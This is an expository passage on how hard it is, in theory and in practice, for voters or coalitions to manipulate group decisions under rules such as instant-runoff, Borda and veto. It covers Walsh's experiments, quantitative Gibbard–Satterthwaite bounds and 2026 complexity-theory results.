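Computational hardness doesn't protect a council's vote on five options under any rule that a computer can count quickly. Trying every ballot stops being practical somewhere between 12 and 15 options, but smarter methods still work beyond that. For twenty options, the greedy method is fast under the Borda rule, Copeland's rule and maximin, and Conitzer and colleagues' method is fast under instant-runoff voting. Hardness could therefore begin to hinder a single, fully informed member only with dozens of options, and only under a few rules.

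### Walsh's experiments with instant-runoff voting

Walsh measured how long the search takes on typical instant-runoff votes. Given every other ballot, his program checked whether one more voter could make a randomly chosen option win. It improved on Conitzer and colleagues' method by abandoning any line of search in which the chosen option was eliminated, and by stopping as soon as it found a ballot that worked. The table gives average times for random ballots on a Pentium 4 desktop computer.

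| Voters and options | Older method | Walsh's method |
|---|---|---|
| 32 of each | 0.63 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| 64 of each | 33 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 128 of each | 1 hour 49 minutes | 177 seconds |

A member who would accept any of several better results has to repeat the search for each of them. With 128 options that means at most 127 searches, or about six hours on Walsh's machine.

When Walsh fixed the number of voters and added options, the search grew roughly in proportion to 1.008^m, where m is the number of options. The proven worst-case bound is 1.62^m. At 128 options, 1.008^m is less than 3, while the bound exceeds 10²⁶. The search grew much faster when voters and options increased together. When both doubled from 64 to 128, the average number of steps rose from 963 to about 159,000, a factor of 165. That is still far below the worst case, in which 64 extra options could multiply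 the work by more than 20 trillion.

Real members' rankings tend to resemble one another, so Walsh also generated correlated ballots. Each ballot made identical ballots more likely, and the second voter had a 50% chance of copying the first. The search then grew even more slowly, at about 1.001 to the power m. He got similar results with real rankings from the ten NASA teams that chose the Voyager trajectories and from a faculty hiring committee at the University of California, Irvine. The NASA teams had ranked only 32 options, and Walsh duplicated them to reach 128, so his largest tests on these data were partly artificial.

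The search was long only when there were many voters and many options. In those votes, a single voter could hardly ever change the result, so a member who stopped searching early would seldom miss a chance to do so. Walsh, summarising this work and his own experiments on the veto rule, reports that almost all of the many millions of elections tested were either easy to manipulate or easy to prove safe from manipulation. In all of these experiments, the manipulator knew all the other ballots, and the instant-runoff tests also broke ties in the manipulator's favour.

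### How often a random misreport succeeds

Walsh studied two voting rules. A more general approach is to strengthen the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which guarantees only that a profitable manipulation exists in at least one profile. In *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) asked how often a randomly chosen misreport succeeds, assuming that voters' rankings are independent and every ranking is equally likely.

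Their answer depends on how far the rule is from a dictatorship. They define this distance as the share of profiles at which the winner would have to change to make the rule a dictatorship. Suppose three members use plurality voting on three options, and a three-way tie goes to member 1's favourite. Member 1's favourite wins at all 216 profiles except the 48 where members 2 and 3 share a different favourite. The distance from dictatorship is therefore 48/216, or about 22%.

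Member 1 can never gain by misreporting under this rule. When all three favourites differ, member 2 can gain by voting for member 3's favourite if member 2 prefers it to member 1's, and the same holds with members 2 and 3 swapped. At least one of them can gain at 36 of the 216 profiles, or one in six. But if you choose a profile, a member and one of the six possible ballots at random, the ballot is a profitable misreport only about one time in 40, because you will often pick the wrong member or the wrong ballot. A member who tries all six ballots will find a profitable one whenever it exists.

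Friedgut and colleagues add up every voter's chance of manipulating successfully with a random ballot at a random profile. In the example, the total is 2/27. They define a rule's distance from having only two possible winners as the probability that its least successful option wins. If this distance and the distance from dictatorship are both at least ε, the total is at least a constant times ε⁶. For *neutral* rules, which treat all options alike, it is at least a constant times ε². The constant for neutral rules is reasonable, but the constant for general rules is so small that the bound is informative only for very large electorates.

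The proof by Friedgut and colleagues starts with a voting rule under which random misreports almost never succeed. Under such a rule, whether A or B wins can depend only slightly on where voters place C. This lets them build a method that compares each pair of options separately and rarely produces a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Quantitative versions of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem show that such a method must be close to a dictatorship, or close to always ranking one particular option first or last. The original rule must then be close to a dictatorship or to having only two possible winners.

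In *The Geometry of Manipulation* (2009), Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel proved that under a neutral rule with n voters and m options, where m is at least four, a random profile is manipulable with probability at least ε²/(10,000 × n³ × m³⁰). Here ε is the rule's distance from dictatorship. They concluded that computational hardness cannot completely hide manipulations.

For a small group, this guarantee is extremely weak. With five members, four options and an ε of one half, the bound is below one in 10²⁴. The group has only about 8 million profiles, so the original theorem, which guarantees at least one manipulable profile, already gives a better bound. The newer bound becomes stronger than the original at 20 members, because it falls only with the cube of the number of members, while each additional member multiplies the number of profiles by 24. Actual success rates can be far higher than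 either bound. In the benchmark of small elections described in the previous section, a random ballot succeeded in 22% of the manipulable cases.

Requiring neutrality excludes rules that a group directing an AI might use, such as one that keeps the AI's current settings after a tie or one that breaks ties alphabetically. Mossel and Rácz removed this requirement in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (2011). Earlier theorems also measured a rule's distance from a set that included every rule with at most two possible winners, even though some of those rules can be manipulated, such as one under which the option with fewer votes wins. Mossel and Rácz instead measured the distance from rules that nobody can manipulate. They acknowledge that their bounds are not tight.

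These theorems count opportunities for manipulation but do not measure how hard they are to find. Friedgut and colleagues point out that when the number of options is fixed, a single voter can try every ballot, and with three options there are only five false ones. The theorems therefore bear on hardness only when there are many options, and even then they leave two gaps. Real preferences are not uniformly random, and for any rule one can construct a pattern of preferences that avoids every manipulable profile. It is also possible that only a few voters can find a manipulation efficiently.

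### How large a coalition must be

Under plurality voting with n voters, a single voter can manipulate at most a share of profiles (combinations of voters' preferences) roughly proportional to 1/√n, so one member has fewer opportunities in a large group. A small coalition can make up for this. If people vote independently and at random, the gap between the leading options is typically around √n votes, much as the number of heads in n coin tosses differs from half by around √n. Ten colluders may therefore be enough to overturn a vote of 100 people, and 100 colluders may be enough in a vote of 10,000.

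Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proved that, under most rules that give points for each position on a ballot, a coalition much smaller than √n almost never changes the result as the number of voters, n, grows, while one much larger almost always can. Walsh describes how Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer extended the result to instant-runoff voting, Copeland's rule and maximin. They also showed that if votes are uniformly random, a simple greedy procedure almost always finds the ballots a larger coalition needs. So in a large vote of this kind, most coalitions are either too small to change the result or large enough to do so without a complex search.

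This left coalitions of about √n members, where hard cases might have been common. Walsh tested them on the veto rule with three options and votes of unequal weight. The chance that a coalition of k members could make its option win was close to 1 − (2/3) × e^(−k/√n). This is one third with no colluders, because the option can win without their help, and rises to about 75% when k is √n and 91% when k is 2√n. Computing whether a coalition could succeed was easy throughout. In Walsh's instant-runoff experiments, a coalition of about √n members who all cast the same ballot could make a randomly chosen option win about half the time. The hardest cases involved smaller coalitions that had little chance of success.

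### When unequal votes are hard to combine

Walsh did find hard cases under the veto rule, but only when everyone outside the coalition vetoed the coalition's option and the coalition had exactly twice their total weight. The coalition could then win only by splitting its vetoes evenly, by weight, between the two rivals. The search was hardest when the largest weights were around 2 to the power k for k colluders. With 20 colluders, those weights are about a million, and a computer can still try all the roughly one million splits. Serious difficulty requires many more colluders with much larger and very precise weights, which is at least conceivable in a vote based on token holdings.

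A single voter outside the coalition can upset this balance. In the earlier example, the other members cast vetoes with a total weight of 99, all against X. A coalition with weights of 90, 60, 30 and 20 could not make X win because its closest split was 110 to 90. Suppose one of the other members, with a weight of 30, vetoes Y instead. X then has a veto weight of 69 and Y has 30. The coalition can add 110 to Y and put 90 on Z, so X has the lowest total and wins. In Walsh's experiments, one random vote of similar weight to the colluders' votes was enough to make manipulation easy. He also argued informally that if votes are independent, hard cases become exponentially rare as the coalition grows.

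### Long lists, packages and free text

An AI could offer a group far more options than a human committee would normally consider. For example, ten yes-or-no decisions can be combined into 1,024 packages, and the number of ways to rank those packages has 2,640 digits. Trying every ranking is infeasible, and even the bound for a search like Walsh's is enormous.

However, members will not rank 1,024 packages by hand, and the obvious ways to simplify the ballot remove most of the protection. If each member names only a first, second and third choice, there are about 1.07 billion possible ballots, and a program that tests a million per second can try them all in 18 minutes. If the group votes on the ten decisions separately, each member has only 1,024 possible combinations of votes.

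A group could let AI assistants produce the long rankings, as the models in WeBuildAI do. But those models build each ranking from a few weights, which can generate only a small fraction of all possible rankings, so a manipulator can search for a useful set of false weights instead of searching through every ranking.

Hardness may hold up better if the group decides in several stages. *The Complexity of Strategic Behavior in Primary Elections* (2026) studies contests in which voters choose nominees before a final vote, much as a group might choose one plan from each category and then pick among the finalists. Finding a voter's best response is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Deciding whether the contest has an equilibrium belongs to a class that theorists consider harder. If the stages follow one another and voters can react to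 earlier results, the problem becomes *PSPACE-complete*, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

These are also worst-case results, and they assume that the contest can grow without limit. A group with three categories and four plans in each can still examine every path. The same caution applies to the NASA vote, where the 32 pairs of trajectories were also packages. They allow about 2.6 × 10³⁵ rankings, but Walsh's program handled votes drawn from those rankings with little search.

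Members might also submit free-text proposals or arguments, which an AI then combines into a decision. The number of possible submissions is practically unlimited, so nobody can try them all. The usual hardness proofs do not apply, because they concern ballots with a fixed format and a precisely defined count. A member also does not need the best possible text. If they can run a copy of the AI, they can draft some proposals, guess what the others will write, and submit whichever draft produces the result they like most. Restricting access to the model would make this harder, but the protection would then come from secrecy rather than computational hardness.

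### Uncertain ballots

Uncertainty about the other ballots can make manipulation hard even under plurality voting. Surugue and Destercke explain that if the other members' preferences are only partly known, evaluating every possible scenario is *#P-hard*, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

Under plurality, fast methods can still answer less ambitious questions. One is whether an option can win in at least one scenario. Another is whether some ballot makes the option win in every scenario where any ballot could, which is called *opportunistic* manipulation. Members who judge a ballot by its worst possible result can also use a fast method. Dey proves that opportunistic manipulation is hard under the Borda rule, maximin and Copeland's rule, although all three are easy to manipulate for a single manipulator who knows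 the other ballots.

An assistant can avoid much of this difficulty by simulating random elections, as in the previous section, instead of calculating the odds exactly. If it simulates 1,000 plausible sets of ballots, its estimate of an option's chance of winning will usually be within about three percentage points of the exact figure. With five options, testing all 120 rankings against 10,000 simulated sets requires 1.2 million counts, which would take about a second at the speed assumed above.

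Sampling works badly when a ballot changes the result only once in a million cases, as may happen when a few large blocks must balance almost exactly for the ballot to matter. The expected gain from voting strategically is then usually tiny, although very high stakes could still make it significant. Sampling also requires a realistic idea of how the others might vote, which faster computers cannot provide. So when uncertainty protects a small group, it is mostly because the assistant lacks information about people's preferences.

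### P versus NP in December 2026

When a group chooses from a short list of options, a computer can already try every ballot quickly, and no recent advance in complexity theory changes that. For long lists, the main question is whether P equals NP, meaning whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If P equals NP, no NP-complete manipulation problem would be hard in the theoretical sense.

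Whether P equals NP was still an open question in early December 2026. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote on 3 December, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), that he believed P does not equal NP but did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, from a human or a machine. But the theorist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Basu and Sabin's *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026), now feels that a proof is not far away.

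Proving whether P equals NP would not settle whether a vote is safe in practice. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use. Existing programs might also work well on the problems people care about even if P differs from NP. Walsh's experiments illustrate this, since a proof that P differs from NP would not make any of his elections harder to manipulate. A practical algorithm for NP-complete problems would end the protection for instant-runoff voting and second-order Copeland. It would not necessarily make PSPACE-complete problems easy, so some contests with several stages could remain hard.

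In November 2026, AI systems proved an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P differs from NP. This counterpart concerns two classes of polynomials, VP and VNP, and how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute them. The best-known example compares the *determinant* and the *permanent* of a square table of numbers. Both add up the same products, but the determinant gives some of them a minus sign. There is a fast way to calculate the determinant. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no arrangement of additions and multiplications calculates the permanent quickly. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs that VP differs from VNP about four hours apart on 24 November, Beijing time.

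新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) reports that, according to the abstract of Anthropic's paper, P versus NP remains unsolved. The paper's theorem concerns an algebraic version of the problem and doesn't directly affect manipulation, which is a yes-or-no question about ballots. It is most closely related to manipulation when ballots are uncertain, because calculating exact odds is a counting problem, as is computing the permanent of a table of zeros and ones. But the theorem rules out only short calculations made of additions and multiplications. An ordinary program can also inspect individual digits and choose its next step accordingly, and an assistant can use estimates instead of exact odds.

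### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Another AI result overturned an assumption about satisfiability, the logic problem behind the hardness proof for second-order Copeland. The problem is to decide whether n variables can be set to true or false so that they meet a list of conditions. Trying every combination takes 2 to the power n steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the assumption, called the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, in 1999. It held that even the best method for *3-SAT*, the version where each condition involves at most three variables, takes time that grows exponentially with n in the worst case.

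OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, that the hypothesis is false. The next day, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented another disproof. An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, and the result has a computer-checked proof. Both companies' algorithms also count how many solutions a problem has. Their running time is 2 to the power of roughly n × log log n / √(log n), an exponent that grows slightly more slowly than n.

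The improvement appears only at sizes that no computer will ever handle. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination on any problem with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's method and estimated that, for problems with as many conditions as variables, it would overtake the best existing methods at about 2⁴²⁰ conditions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate is 2 to the power of 8.6 billion variables. Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm built on the same kind of grid could offer an improvement on the general problem below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so adjusting the details will not make the approach usable.

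Manipulation also remains NP-hard despite the disproof. If the hypothesis had been true, P would have differed from NP, but its being false does not imply that they are equal. Leslie Goldberg of the University of Oxford made this point in Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026), adding that the result should not count as progress on P versus NP.

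However, theorists can now say less precisely how slow a method must be. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many lower bounds survive in a slightly weaker form under the older Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990 and which the new algorithms do not contradict. Suppose a hardness proof turns a 3-SAT problem of size s into a manipulation problem of size s². The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) implied that the work grows at least exponentially with the square root of the manipulation problem's size. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, the exponent can be slightly smaller, but on some arbitrarily large problems it must still exceed the size raised to any fixed power below one half, such as 0.49.

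The new algorithms may not even improve the theoretical limits for searching over rankings. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) examines several network problems whose natural translation into satisfiability needs about n × log n variables for a network of n points. With that many variables, the new running times are no better than exponential in n. Rankings raise the same difficulty, because describing an order of m options takes about m × log m true-or-false variables. For instant-runoff voting, such a translation would give a running time that eventually grows faster than the 1.62 to the power m that Conitzer and colleagues had already achieved. A more compact translation might do better, but the crossover sizes would still be too large for it to help any real voter.
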